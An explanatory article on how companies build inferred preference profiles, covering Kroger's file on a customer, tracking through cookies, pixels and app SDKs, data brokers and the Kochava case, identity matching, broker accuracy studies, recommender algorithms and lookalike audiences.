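# Inferred preference profiles: how companies predict what people want, and whether the predictions exceed self-knowledge

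## What an inferred profile is

An inferred profile is a set of conclusions that a company has drawn about a person from their behaviour, mostly without asking them. Supermarkets, social networks, advertising firms and chatbot makers all keep such profiles. A profile might include guesses about a customer's income, whether they like crime novels and how likely they are to buy something this week. The company uses these guesses to choose which advertisements, posts and discounts the customer sees. Both enthusiasts and critics have said that the profiles are more accurate than people's knowledge of themselves, which is a much bigger claim than that they help to sell things.

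Hazem Salem, an electrical engineer in Happy Valley, Oregon, used the state's privacy law to request his file from the grocery chain Kroger. Kroger sent him 62 pages, which Consumer Reports describes in *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles*. The company had classed him as "non-loyal". Salem belongs to Kroger's free loyalty programme and lives a few blocks from Fred Meyer, a supermarket the chain owns. He shops there only occasionally, for oat milk, Tillamook ice cream and other things he can't find elsewhere. Most of his family's food comes from WinCo, a cheaper shop farther away.

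Salem never told Kroger where he buys the rest of his food, and no single receipt shows it, because loyal and occasional customers can buy the same things. The label must come from the pattern of his purchases, presumably the long gaps and short shopping lists, though Kroger keeps the exact factors confidential. The label may well cost him money. Kroger sends its members personalised discounts every week and says past purchases are the chief factor in choosing them, so Consumer Reports concludes that Salem probably gets fewer of the best ones. That conclusion is reasonable, but the magazine reports no comparison of his coupons with a loyal customer's.

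Kroger got the loyalty label right. Much of the rest of the file is a mess:

| Kroger's entry | Salem's actual situation |
|---|---|
| Female | Male |
| Household of two | Family of three |
| High school degree | College graduate |
| Income about $66,000 | Six figures |
| Cruise likelihood 6 out of 7 | Does not want a cruise |
| Travel likelihood: domestic 2, international 4 out of 7 | Travels far more within the US |
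| Cat 4, dog 4 out of 7 | No pets |

The pet scores of 4 are in the middle of a seven-point scale and may mean only that Kroger didn't know, but that doesn't explain the incorrect gender.

### Traces, inferences and decisions

A *behavioural trace* is a record of something a person did, such as a click, a purchase, a location or a chat message. Kroger's customers use a loyalty card in more than 95 percent of transactions, and The Markup (2023) found that the company combines loyalty card records with data from its apps, Bluetooth beacons and facial recognition systems in its stores, and data brokers, which are firms that trade in personal information.

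An *inference* is a conclusion about a person that they did not state and that no single trace contains. An *inferred profile* is the stored set of inferences about one person. It can consist of numbers (Salem's 6 out of 7 for cruises) or category labels ("non-loyal"). A chatbot company can also store it as sentences, as in the "algorithmic self-portraits" that *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on.

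Legal definitions are similar. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) lists "married", "homeowner" and "likely voter" as typical inferences, and adds that an inference belongs to a profile only if the business uses it to predict something about the consumer. For example, a shop that works out a customer's nine-digit postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it has not built a profile.

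The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), by the Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body on data protection, borrow a three-stage description of profiling from the Council of Europe: collect data, search them automatically for correlations, and apply the correlations to an individual. For example, a company that wants to use grocery purchases to predict which customers might want a cruise starts with customers it already knows have taken one, perhaps from a survey or a data broker. It looks for groceries that those customers buy more often than everyone else does. Then it scores all its other customers on how closely their purchases match, including people who have never shown any interest in cruises.

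So a customer's score rests largely on facts about other people. The Article 29 Working Party describes profiling as inferring something about a person from "the qualities of others who appear statistically similar". Such scores can be right on average but wrong about Salem. His score is also limited by how well the company's data represents his life, and a shop that sells him little besides oat milk and ice cream has an unrepresentative sample.

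*Personalisation* means using a person's profile to choose what to show, tell, offer or charge them. It is separate from profiling, because a company can profile people without making decisions about them. A data broker, for example, may sort people into segments and sell the lists to clients, who decide how to use them. Some decisions also involve no profiling, such as when a speed camera triggers a fine, which is one of the Working Party's examples.

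This separation matters when something goes wrong, because a true inference may do more harm than a false one. The entry that Kroger got right is the most plausible reason Salem misses out on discounts. The incorrect entries for his income and education might also count against him, since Kroger says it may use demographic data to filter its audiences, but how much they count is unknown.

People outside the company usually see only the last step, such as an advertisement. Tanya O'Carroll, a Londoner who works on technology policy, found out in 2017 that she was pregnant. Within weeks, before she had told people in her private life, her Facebook advertisements filled up with babies and motherhood. According to the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*, she concluded that Facebook "had already determined that I was pregnant". Facebook may have inferred this, but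 an advertiser might also have targeted women of her age, or she might have looked at a page that revealed her pregnancy. The advertisements alone don't show which happened, and the data behind them remains unknown. She sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, and the company eventually agreed to stop using her personal data to target advertisements at her.

### Tastes, traits and the next action

Profiles can describe different kinds of things, and the kind affects how a profile can be checked. A *taste* is a liking for something, such as oat milk or jazz. A *lasting trait*, such as age, education, personality or political leaning, changes slowly or never. The *next action* is something the customer will do within a given period, such as buy, cancel or click.

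The advertising trade uses a similar division. Sellers of audience data used to invent their own names for segments, so one vendor's "Auto-intenders" were another's "In-market for cars". IAB Tech Lab's *Audience Taxonomy*, an industry standard, now labels each segment as demographic, interest-based or purchase-intent. The two divisions match closely, except that "demographic" is narrower than "lasting trait" because it leaves out personality.

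Salem's file shows how easy it is to confuse the categories. A "cruise likelihood" of 6 out of 7 could mean that he likes the idea of cruises or that he will soon book one. Consumer Reports took the score to be about what he wants and marked it wrong because he doesn't want to go. It could be marked as a forecast only if it came with a date.

Some forecasts of a person's next action cover a fixed period. Google Analytics, a tool that website owners use to study their visitors, calculates a purchase probability for each active user. Google's *Predictive metrics* defines this as the chance that someone active in the last 28 days will buy within the next 7. The tool also calculates a churn probability, the chance that someone active in the last 7 days will not return in the next 7. Each visitor's forecast is based on the records of many others. To train the model, Google requires at least 1,000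 returning users who bought or churned, depending on the forecast, and at least 1,000 who did not.

Website owners can also use the same tool's forecasts to decide whom to advertise to. Google offers them a ready-made audience called "Likely 7-day purchasers", which contains everyone above the 90th percentile for purchase probability, and suggests sending these people a follow-up advertising campaign. "Likely" here means more likely to buy than the other visitors, so on a site with 1,000 scored users the audience contains roughly 100 people, whether their chance of buying is 60 percent or 2 percent.

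### Three claims inside one

*Better than they know themselves* (Razinsky, 2023) quotes the inventor and AI forecaster Ray Kurzweil, who said that Google would come to know its users better than their partners do and "Better, perhaps, than even yourself". It also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said that corporations and governments "know you better than you know yourself". The commercial stake is large because companies sell advertisers the ability to reach the right person. Meta took $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

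"Better" is ambiguous in these sentences. Razinsky, who doubts that algorithmic knowledge can stand in for self-understanding at all, notes that it might mean sooner, more completely or with less bias. For testing, it is more useful to ask what the profile is supposed to be better at. The answers give three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

**The behaviour claim is that the profile predicts what you will do better than you can.** This is the easiest claim to test. A tester could ask Salem how often he will shop at Fred Meyer next month, get Kroger's forecast, and then count his visits. The count is an *external criterion*, a measure of the truth that doesn't depend on the person's own answers or on the profile. The test needs Salem's prediction because a model that is more accurate than guesswork, or than last year's model, has not been shown to be more accurate than he is. A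 company that sends coupons to its likeliest buyers also changes the behaviour it is trying to forecast, so a fair test would withhold the coupons or send them regardless of the score.

**The trait claim is that the profile measures what you are like better than your own answers do.** Psychologists call those answers *self-report*, and usually collect them with a questionnaire. A diploma can settle a question about education, and there Salem's own answer is clearly more accurate than Kroger's. Extraversion has no comparable record, so researchers often build a model to reproduce people's questionnaire scores and then check it against those same scores. This treats the questionnaire as the truth, so the profile can at best match it. Showing that the profile does better requires a third measure, such as recorded behaviour that the trait should predict.

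**The wants claim** is that the profile knows what you want better than you do. Even the standard for judging this claim is disputed. A *behavioural preference* is what a person's choices suggest they want, and a *considered preference* is what they say they want on reflection. Suppose Salem, who says he doesn't want a cruise, books one next spring. The booking would support Kroger on the behaviour claim, but it wouldn't show whether he wanted the cruise, because he might have discovered a new taste or given in to a relative or a very good discount.

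One correct claim in a profile is little evidence that the others are correct. For example, Kroger could correctly predict the day Salem will next buy oat milk and still wrongly record him as a woman.

### Reading the accuracy figures: correlation and AUC

Studies of profiling tend to report accuracy in one of two ways. For quantities such as age or a personality score, they use a *correlation*, written r, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures move together. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation. Suppose a profile and a personality test each score five people from 1 to 5 for how outgoing they are, and the average is 3 on both.

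| Person | Profile | Test | Profile minus 3 | Test minus 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | -2 | -1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1 | -2 | -2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The products add up to 4. To get r, we divide that by a measure of how spread out the scores are. For this measure, we square the numbers in each "minus 3" column, add up the squares in each column (10 and 10), multiply the two sums and take the square root, which gives 10. So r = 4/10 = 0.4. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reported the same r for extraversion predicted from Facebook Likes.

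In the table, where r is 0.4, the profile gets the general trend right but is badly wrong about D. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, in this case 16 percent. An advertiser could profitably use such a profile to look for the more outgoing half of a million people, but it would be a poor basis for telling D what D is like. Correlation also ignores constant errors. If Kroger underestimated every customer's income by exactly $40,000, r would still be 1.

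The usual measure for yes-or-no predictions is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model scores a random person whose answer is yes above a random person whose answer is no, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives cruise scores of 6 and 3 to two customers who went on a cruise last year, and 5, 2 and 1 to three who didn't. The customer with a 6 scores higher than all three who didn't go, and the customer with a 3 scores higher than two of them. That is five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

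A model can have a respectable AUC even when most of the people it flags are flagged wrongly, so this figure doesn't mean "right about 83 percent of people". Suppose 20 of 1,000 customers will book a cruise, and a model flags 200 customers, including 16 of those 20. Its AUC is about 0.81, yet 184 of the 200 people it flagged, or 92 percent, won't book. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it compares one person from each group at a time, while on the customer list the people who won't book outnumber those who will by 49 to 1.

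## Collecting traces and linking them to one person

Before a company can infer anything about someone, it has to work out which traces belong to that person. This is hard because people use several devices, share some of them with their families and mostly browse without giving a name.

### From a click to a row in a database

Suppose Anna looks at a kettle on a shop's website. The shop's server logs the time, the page, her network address (the number that identifies her internet connection) and the contents of a *cookie*, a small file that the shop stored in her browser on an earlier visit. The cookie holds a random ID, say 58213, so the shop can add the kettle to its list of items viewed in that browser. If Anna logs in or pays, the shop can put her name on the list. *First-party* data is data that a company collects from its own customers, such as Kroger's loyalty card records or the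 messages people type to a chatbot.

The page may also contain a *tracking pixel*, an invisible image or piece of code that Anna's browser fetches from another company's server. The request includes the page's address and that company's own cookie. If the company also has pixels on a recipe site and a clinic's site, it receives the same cookie ID from all three and can link the visits, even though the sites never share their logs. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) quotes a figure that nine in ten of the 500 most popular websites were passing visitor data to outside companies in 2016. FedEx has since agreed to pay nearly $3 million over claims by California's privacy agency that it shared website visitors' data with advertisers without telling the visitors, as Law360 reports in *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine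 Over Ad Tracking*.

Phone apps leak data through *software development kits* (SDKs), ready-made packages of code that developers add to their apps, often to show advertisements. Once a user gives an Android app access to the phone's location, every SDK in the app has access too. In the summer of 2026, the digital rights group EFF identified four advertising SDKs that collect location by default from any app with that permission. One belongs to InMobi, which says it reaches more than two billion users and tells developers that sharing location typically brings in more revenue.

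EFF also intercepted the traffic from a test phone. Two apps, QR Scanner and GPS Speedometer, were sending precise coordinates to BidMachine, an advertising company whose documentation said it didn't collect them. BidMachine corrected the documentation after EFF got in touch, but kept the default. Users have downloaded QR Scanner more than 50 million times and GPS Speedometer more than 10 million times. A speedometer app can't work without location, so its users can hardly refuse permission. Verve, another of the four companies, rounds the coordinates in its published code, but EFF calculates that this still places a phone within about half a square mile.

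When an app has an advertising space to fill, advertising companies can auction it through *real-time bidding*, sending details about the user, which can include location data, to potential bidders. Each targeted advertisement can expose those details to thousands of advertisers and data brokers, according to EFF. Some brokers join the auctions to collect the data as well as to bid. In 2025, a hack of the location broker Gravy Analytics revealed thousands of apps as possible sources of its data. Many of the developers told journalists that they had no relationship with the company. The auctions could explain how it got data from their apps.

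Large platforms buy data as well as collecting it. In December 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies, including Amazon, Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, to describe their practices. The FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024) reports that many of them held data about people who didn't use their services, and that some bought details such as household income from brokers. Many had no written policy on when to delete data. The companies often couldn't list all the data points they collected or all the outsiders they shared them with, but the FTC also accuses them of stonewalling, so some may have known more than they admitted.

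### Exact and probable matches

At this point, Anna's data is spread across several databases. One identifies her by a cookie, another by a customer number and a third by a *mobile advertising ID*. Her phone's operating system assigns the advertising ID so that companies can track what she does on the phone and send her targeted advertisements. The ID contains no name, but businesses regularly link it to names and addresses, according to an FTC complaint that the law firm WilmerHale (2023) summarises.

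The most reliable way to join two records is to find an identifier that appears in both, such as an email address or phone number. Companies that don't want to exchange readable addresses can *hash* them first. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same string. If a shop and an advertising firm both hash Anna's email address with the same function, they get identical strings and know they share a customer. Hashing doesn't make her anonymous, since the string links records as well as the address does, and anyone who has her address can compute it. Exact matching misses a link if she gives her work address to one company and her private address to the other. It rarely creates a false link, except when two people share an account.

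When two devices share no identifier, a company can still estimate the probability that they belong to the same person. Suppose a laptop and four phones use the same home network every evening. Each phone belongs to a different member of the household, and one of these four people also owns the laptop. Before the company considers other evidence, the probability that the laptop belongs to Anna, who owns one of the phones, is 1 in 4, or odds of 1 to 3.

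Timing can improve this guess. Suppose the laptop and Anna's phone both leave the home network in the morning and appear together on an office network. If this happens on 90 percent of days when one person owns both devices, and on 10 percent of days when different people own them, observing it multiplies the odds of a single owner by 9, making them 9 to 3. Suppose both devices then visit the same fishing forum within an hour. If that is four times as likely with one owner, the odds rise to 36 to 3, a probability of about 92 percent.

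A company that accepts every match at 92 percent will be wrong about 8 percent of the time, and each error puts one person's browsing into someone else's profile. The true error rate could be higher, because the calculation treats the clues as independent. For example, a couple who commute to the same office and both like fishing would match on both clues despite being two people.

### Three records about one phone

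The example below shows the risk of joining records. Its details are invented, but the FTC accused Kochava, an Idaho data broker, of selling all three kinds of record in it.

| Record | Contents | What it shows alone |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Phone 7F3A is at 40 Station Road every third Tuesday from 9 to 1 | Someone visits a building with a café, a dentist and a cancer clinic |
| App use | Phone 7F3A opens a medication reminder twice a day | Someone takes medicine |
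| Contact details | Phone 7F3A belongs to Anna Reed, 41, mother of two | Roughly what her neighbours know |

When linked by the phone's ID, the records suggest that Anna Reed has cancer. None of them contains a diagnosis, and she may not have told anyone she is ill. The conclusion could be false even though the IDs match exactly, because she might be driving her father to his appointments and taking pills for her blood pressure.

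Kochava's actual products were much bigger, according to allegations summarised by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc* (2024). Its location feed covered 125 million users a month, was accurate to within 10 metres and recorded each device more than 90 times a day on average. A second product tracked activity in over 275,000 apps, and a third held up to 300 data points on each of more than 300 million people. The FTC alleged that a customer could combine these products to find the name and home address of a woman who visits a particular building, and check whether she has an app for identifying cancer symptoms.

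Kochava denied this, saying that its feeds were separate products "without linkages to one another" and that customers couldn't buy all the data. The judge let the case continue without deciding who was right, because at that stage a court has to assume the allegations are true. But Lawfare quotes Kochava's description of its data marketplace, in which the company says it can tie IDs to a single user with a "match key" such as an email address, phone number or advertising ID. That is hard to reconcile with its defence, unless the marketing was exaggerated.

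The judge had earlier noted that conclusions drawn from location alone can be unreliable, but he thought that daily use of an app for managing cancer treatment "leaves little to the imagination".

### The categories that brokers sell

Most advertisers buy segments with labels such as "expecting parents" or "sports interested" rather than Anna's raw records. The most common purchases are basic demographics. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, by Neumann and Tucker, reports that 76 percent of firms buy segments based on age, 61 percent on gender and 50 percent on household income. Other segments are much more sensitive. In February 2026 the FTC wrote to 13 brokers whose products revealed that people were in the armed forces, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026).

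Brokers keep their methods secret, but they basically guess people's traits from their browsing. Someone who reads about make-up is probably a woman, and someone who reads about pensions is probably older. Neumann and colleagues checked the guesses of 19 leading brokers in late 2016. They matched the brokers' cookies with those of a survey panel whose members had stated their age, gender and interests, and counted how many people with each label fitted it.

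| Label | Labelled people who fit | Share of the population who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Male, 25 to 54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Age 18 to 24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Age 25 to 34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Age 35 to 44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

So on average, a person a broker labelled as male was more likely to be a woman than a man. Accuracy ranged from 25.7 to 62.7 percent across brokers. Shared computers seem to be part of the problem, because accuracy for gender was 37.2 percent in households with children and 51.4 percent in those without.

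The brokers may not have done worse than chance. The 50 percent benchmark is for the general population, so if the panel had more women than men, random labels would also have scored below 50 percent. The benchmark for men aged 25 to 54 is too broad, because for most of the comparisons the researchers could test only men aged 25 to 44. That group would make up about 18 percent of internet users on the study's own age figures, which makes 24.4 percent modestly better than chance.

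The interest figures probably overstate how well the brokers do. A panel member counted as interested in travel if they wanted to travel at least once, for business or pleasure, or wanted to read about it. The 56 percent benchmark is the share of Australians who own a passport, and surely more people than that would like to travel.

Inaccurate data can still be worth buying when advertising space is expensive. In a separate test, the researchers asked six advertising platforms to show a charity's advertisement to men aged 25 to 54. The platforms could choose both the data and the websites, and on average 59 percent of the advertisements reached the right group. According to the study, a thousand banner advertisements cost $4.20 with targeting and $1.67 without. Dividing these prices by the share of advertisements that reach the right men gives a cost per thousand of about $7.12 with targeting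 and $6.30 without, so targeting wastes money on banners. For video, where the space is expensive, targeting cuts the cost from about $45 to $32.

These results all describe browser cookies in 2016 and can't be generalized to every broker today. Shared computers should cause fewer errors in records tied to a loyalty card or phone number, though Kroger's file on Hazem Salem shows that such records can still be wrong.

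Buyers also struggle to find out what they are paying for. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on conversations overheard by smart devices. According to the FTC's complaints, the service used no voice data. The firms were reselling email lists from other brokers at a large markup, and the advertisements didn't reliably reach the areas customers had asked for. The firms agreed to pay $930,000, and the FTC finalised the orders in August 2026.

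### Cookies, phone IDs and new limits in 2026

Losing one identifier makes some matches harder or less certain, but it doesn't stop collection. Blocking third-party cookies stops a company that relies on them from linking Anna's visits to the shop, the recipe site and the clinic. The shop still keeps its own log, and if she types her email address at the checkout, it can hash the address and use that to match her. A phone app without permission to see her location can estimate it roughly from her network address, and EFF's tests show that apps were still sending precise locations to advertising companies in the summer of 2026.

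Legal limits have mostly targeted location data. In June 2026 Techdirt reported that the US Supreme Court had ruled 8-1 for the communications regulator in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' location data. The FTC has also begun to examine how companies use data. In October it ordered nine airlines, ride-hailing firms and food-delivery firms to provide information on personalised pricing and pay.

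Kochava agreed to a settlement with the FTC in May 2026. The proposed order, which needed a judge's signature to take effect, would bar Kochava and the subsidiary that took over its broker business from selling sensitive location data unless the person has expressly consented and the data is used for a service they asked for. White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data* (2026) lists the places that count as sensitive, including medical facilities, religious organisations, schools and domestic violence shelters. The order would also let people find out who had bought their location data and have it deleted.

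A post on Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, argues that the order is weaker than earlier ones against brokers because it covers fewer sensitive places and doesn't ban the company's own use of the data. The order would prevent the sale of data on Anna's visits to the clinic unless she agreed to it, but it doesn't cover the record of her medication app or the file with her name and address.

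## Predicting tastes from past choices

Once a company has linked a person's traces, it can guess what else that person would like. A *recommender system* makes these guesses and uses them to choose which films, songs or products to show. It usually does so without asking people what they like, because few people rate what they watch, while a streaming service records everything they play.

### A table that is almost empty

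People's past choices can be recorded in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Hu, Koren and Volinsky built one from a digital television service's data in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008). It had about 300,000 rows, one for each set-top box, and about 17,000 columns, one for each programme that aired over four weeks. Each cell held the number of times the box had played the programme, so 0.7 meant 70 percent of one showing. About 32 million of the 5.1 billion cells, or 0.6 percent, had anything in them. The recommender must predict which of the empty cells belong to programmes the household would enjoy.

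*Collaborative filtering* predicts a person's tastes from other people's choices, on the assumption that people who agreed before will agree again. If Anna and Ben have watched the same six crime dramas and Ben has also watched a seventh, Anna will probably like the seventh too. A common variant compares programmes instead of people. It treats two programmes as similar if the same households watch both, and recommends programmes similar to the ones Anna has already seen. Neither method needs information about the programmes' content.

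An empty cell may mean that Anna dislikes the programme or that she has never heard of it. A full cell is ambiguous too, since she might have fallen asleep with the television on. Hu and colleagues therefore split each cell into two numbers. The *preference* is 1 if the household watched any of the programme and 0 if it didn't. The *confidence* measures how strongly that value should count, and in the simplest version it equals 1 plus 40 times the number of viewings. Two full viewings give a confidence of 81, while an empty cell gets 1, so it counts as only very weak evidence of dislike. They also gave less weight to programmes that came on without a change of channel. The third programme in a row counted for half, and the fifth for almost nothing.

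### People and programmes as coordinates

*Matrix factorisation* gives every person and every item an *embedding*, a list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map. To predict how much a person will like an item, the computer calculates the *dot product* of the two embeddings by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results.

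Suppose Anna's embedding is (0.9, 0.2), programme A's is (0.8, 0.1) and programme B's is (0.1, 0.9). Her score for A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Her score for B is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the system recommends A.

Nobody types these coordinates in. The computer looks for the embeddings that make the following total as small as possible:

total = Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ|x|² + Σ|y|²)

The first sum covers every cell in the table, including the empty ones. In each cell, p is the preference, c is the confidence and x·y is the dot product of the person's and the programme's embeddings. If Anna watched programme A twice, her score of 0.74 misses the target of 1 by 0.26. Squaring that and multiplying by the confidence, 81, adds about 5.5 to the total. If she has never watched B, her score of 0.27 misses the target of 0 by about the same amount but adds only 0.07. Training therefore does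 much more to raise her score for A than to lower her score for B.

The second part of the total is a penalty on large numbers, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could fit flukes in the data, such as the evening when Anna's guest chose the film.

To find the minimum, Hu and colleagues hold the programmes' embeddings fixed and calculate the best embedding for each household, then hold the households' embeddings fixed and calculate the best one for each programme. About ten rounds of this are usually enough.

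To test the result, they ranked all programmes for each household and checked where the ones it watched the following week appeared on the list. They left out programmes the household had watched before, because repeat viewing is much easier to predict. In the table below, 0 percent is the top of the list and 100 percent is the bottom.

| Method | Average position of what the household watched |
|---|---|
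| Random order | 50% |
| Most popular first | 16.46% |
| Similar programmes | 10.74% |
| Matrix factorisation, 200 numbers per embedding | 8.35% |

Matrix factorisation performed best, as it did in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) cites that contest as proof of the method's superiority. The confidence weights were essential, because without them the score of a model with 100 numbers per embedding worsened from 8.56 to 10.49 percent, hardly better than the simpler method's.

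The second row shows that, on this measure, a list identical for every household achieves about four-fifths of the model's improvement over random order. A programme 8.35 percent of the way down a list of 17,000 is in roughly 1,400th place. The researchers didn't ask viewers what they planned to watch, so the test can't show whether the model predicted their choices better than they could have themselves.

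### Dimensions without names

It is tempting to read the first number in Anna's embedding as her taste for crime and the second as her taste for comedy. But the total that the computer minimises depends only on the dot products and on the lengths of the embeddings. If you rotate every embedding by the same angle, all the coordinates change and the predictions stay the same:

| | Original | Rotated |
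|---|---|---|
| Anna | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.70, −0.60) |
| Programme A | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.56, −0.58) |
| Programme B | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.78, 0.46) |
| Anna's score for A | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Anna's score for B | 0.27 | 0.27 |

So the individual numbers have no fixed meaning, and the useful information is in which people and items are close together. A system can therefore act on a trait that nobody has labelled. If people who have recently given up alcohol tend to watch and buy similar things, their embeddings will be close together, and each of them will get recommendations that suit someone who has given up alcohol. The company has no such category in its database and may not know that it is treating these people as a group.

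Hu and colleagues found a way to trace a recommendation back to the viewing behind it. In one example, their system recommended *Life in the E.R.* to a household. The five watched programmes that contributed most were *Adoption Stories*, *Deliver Me*, *Baby Diaries*, *I Lost It!* and *Bringing Home Baby*, which the researchers describe as medical documentaries. These five accounted for only 35 percent of the recommendation, and many other programmes accounted for the rest. The model contains no entry for pregnancy or adoption, though someone reading the list might wonder whether a person in the household was pregnant or hoping to adopt.

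Hazem Salem could check Kroger's labels against the facts of his life, but he couldn't have interpreted a list of 200 decimals. A company can, however, train a second model to predict named traits from this kind of data.

### Reading actions in order

Matrix factorisation ignores the order of events. A household that watches a documentary about pregnancy and then one about newborns gets the same embedding as a household that watches them in reverse order. *Sequence models* use the order of a person's past actions to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Most are *transformers*, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and learn how much weight to give each past action.

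*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix model that composes each viewer's homepage row by row. The model uses the viewer's past actions, along with details such as the device and time of day. Each action is recorded as four codes: the title, what the viewer did, how long ago, and for how long. What a viewer does in one session quickly changes the next recommendations, and the effect fades after a day or two. Richer data about the viewer cut the prediction error by about 6.9 percent, while making the model seven and a half times larger cut it by 1.3 percent. The two experiments weren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

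*TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube model that uses a few thousand of a person's most recent views and their last 50 searches. It was trained to predict a sample of what the person will watch over the next 24 hours. The model produces an embedding of 1,152 numbers, plus 40 short codes for separate interests, because a single embedding tends to average a person's interests together. Other YouTube models use both to rank videos. Given ten guesses at the kind of video a person would watch next, the model got one right 29 percent of the time, which is impressive given how many kinds of video there are.

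Advertising models work in a similar way. Meta's largest user model compresses thousands of actions into 2,048 numbers, and Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, found that longer histories improved predictions more per unit of computing than any change to the model's shape. But Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, report in *Memento* that models trained on the last 30 days can lose more than half their predictive performance on patterns from six months earlier, which is a problem for predicting seasonal shopping. Their solution is to search more than a year of each person's history for the parts most relevant to the advertisement.

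ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses histories of up to 10,000 actions. In *SepLRM*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) process each history once and share the result among many of the company's models, because processing it separately for every model would take too much computing power. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a single sequence model at the Russian streaming service Yandex Music that replaced more than 15 tools for finding songs, along with the models that ranked the songs.

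All these companies tested their systems on live users, comparing a group that got the new system with a group that kept the old one:

| Service | Paper | Change against the old system |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix homepage | Wang and colleagues | Main engagement measure +0.24% |
| YouTube | Liu and colleagues | Watch time up to +0.13% |
| Facebook Feed and Reels advertising | Xiong and colleagues | Conversions +4.3% |
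| Facebook Feed and Reels advertising | Chen and colleagues (Meta) | Click rate +1% |
| ByteDance advertising | Chen and colleagues (ByteDance) | Value to advertisers +2.1% |
| Yandex Music on smart speakers | *Sona Technical Report* | Listening time +6.3% |

Some of these gains are tiny for any one person. An extra 0.13 percent is about five seconds a day for someone who watches YouTube for an hour a day. The old systems were already personalised, though, so the table doesn't show the total effect of personalisation.

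The gains in accuracy are often smaller than the gains in revenue, so a company can make a lot of money from them without knowing anyone very well. Meta's 4.3 percent rise in conversions, meaning purchases and other actions that advertisers want, came with a fall of only about 0.25 percent in prediction error. Meta values that rise at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. On ByteDance's shopping data, adding the long history raised the AUC from 0.841 to 0.850, so the model still put about 15 percent of pairs in the wrong order.

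More history keeps helping, at least for a while. *KuaFu* (2026) describes an online retail system that switched from one year of behaviour to two, and from monthly updates to weekly ones. Sales rose by 1.37 percent compared with a group that kept the old profiles for ten months. Because both changes were made at once, the test can't show how much of the gain came from the extra year.

### Lookalike audiences

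Embeddings also help advertisers find strangers who resemble their customers. A running-shoe shop, for example, can give an advertising platform a list of its best customers. The platform matches the list to its users and then looks for similar users, who are called a *lookalike audience*. Facebook introduced the service in 2013, according to *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (2021).

*Finding Lookalike Customers for E-Commerce Marketing* (2023) describes Walmart's version. Walmart first finds the customers whose embeddings are most similar to those of the customers on the list, then ranks them by similarity or with a separate model. The behavior used to build the embeddings may have nothing to do with the product. *Real-time Attention Based Look-alike Model for Recommender System* (2019) describes how WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, built general-purpose embeddings from what people read, watched,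 bought and listened to, and reused them to extend audiences.

On Google's platform, a list needs just over 100 matched people. Google's *Use Lookalike segments to grow your audience* describes three segment sizes, meant to include the 2.5, 5 or 10 percent of users in the target area who are most similar to those on the list. As with Google's ready-made audience of likely purchasers, the percentage sets only the size of the group, so a shop with unusual customers may get people who barely resemble them.

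Even these limits have loosened. Search Engine Land reported that from March 2026, Google would treat lookalike audiences in Demand Gen campaigns only as a signal and could also reach people outside them who seemed likely to buy. Advertisers can opt out, according to Google's *Use Lookalike segments in Demand Gen campaigns as a Targeting Constraint*. PPC Land's *Google video campaigns gain the Lookalike reach controls Demand Gen lost* explains that the fixed percentages still apply in video campaigns.

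Lookalikes could also explain the baby advertisements that Tanya O'Carroll saw on Facebook. A shop could have uploaded a list of expectant mothers, and Facebook could have found that her recent behaviour resembled theirs. In that case nobody would have recorded her as pregnant or asked Facebook to target pregnant women. A lookalike audience can also copy the make-up of the original list, including its balance of men and women, which matters more when the advertisement is for a job.

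### Few data, shared screens and popular titles

Collaborative filtering has no data to predict from when a customer is new (an empty row) or a programme is new (an empty column). This is the *cold start* problem. Netflix reduces it for new titles by combining the usual embedding with one based on the synopsis, cast, transcript and the video itself. New customers are harder because they have no comparable description. Hu and colleagues' model did clearly worse on households with almost no viewing history.

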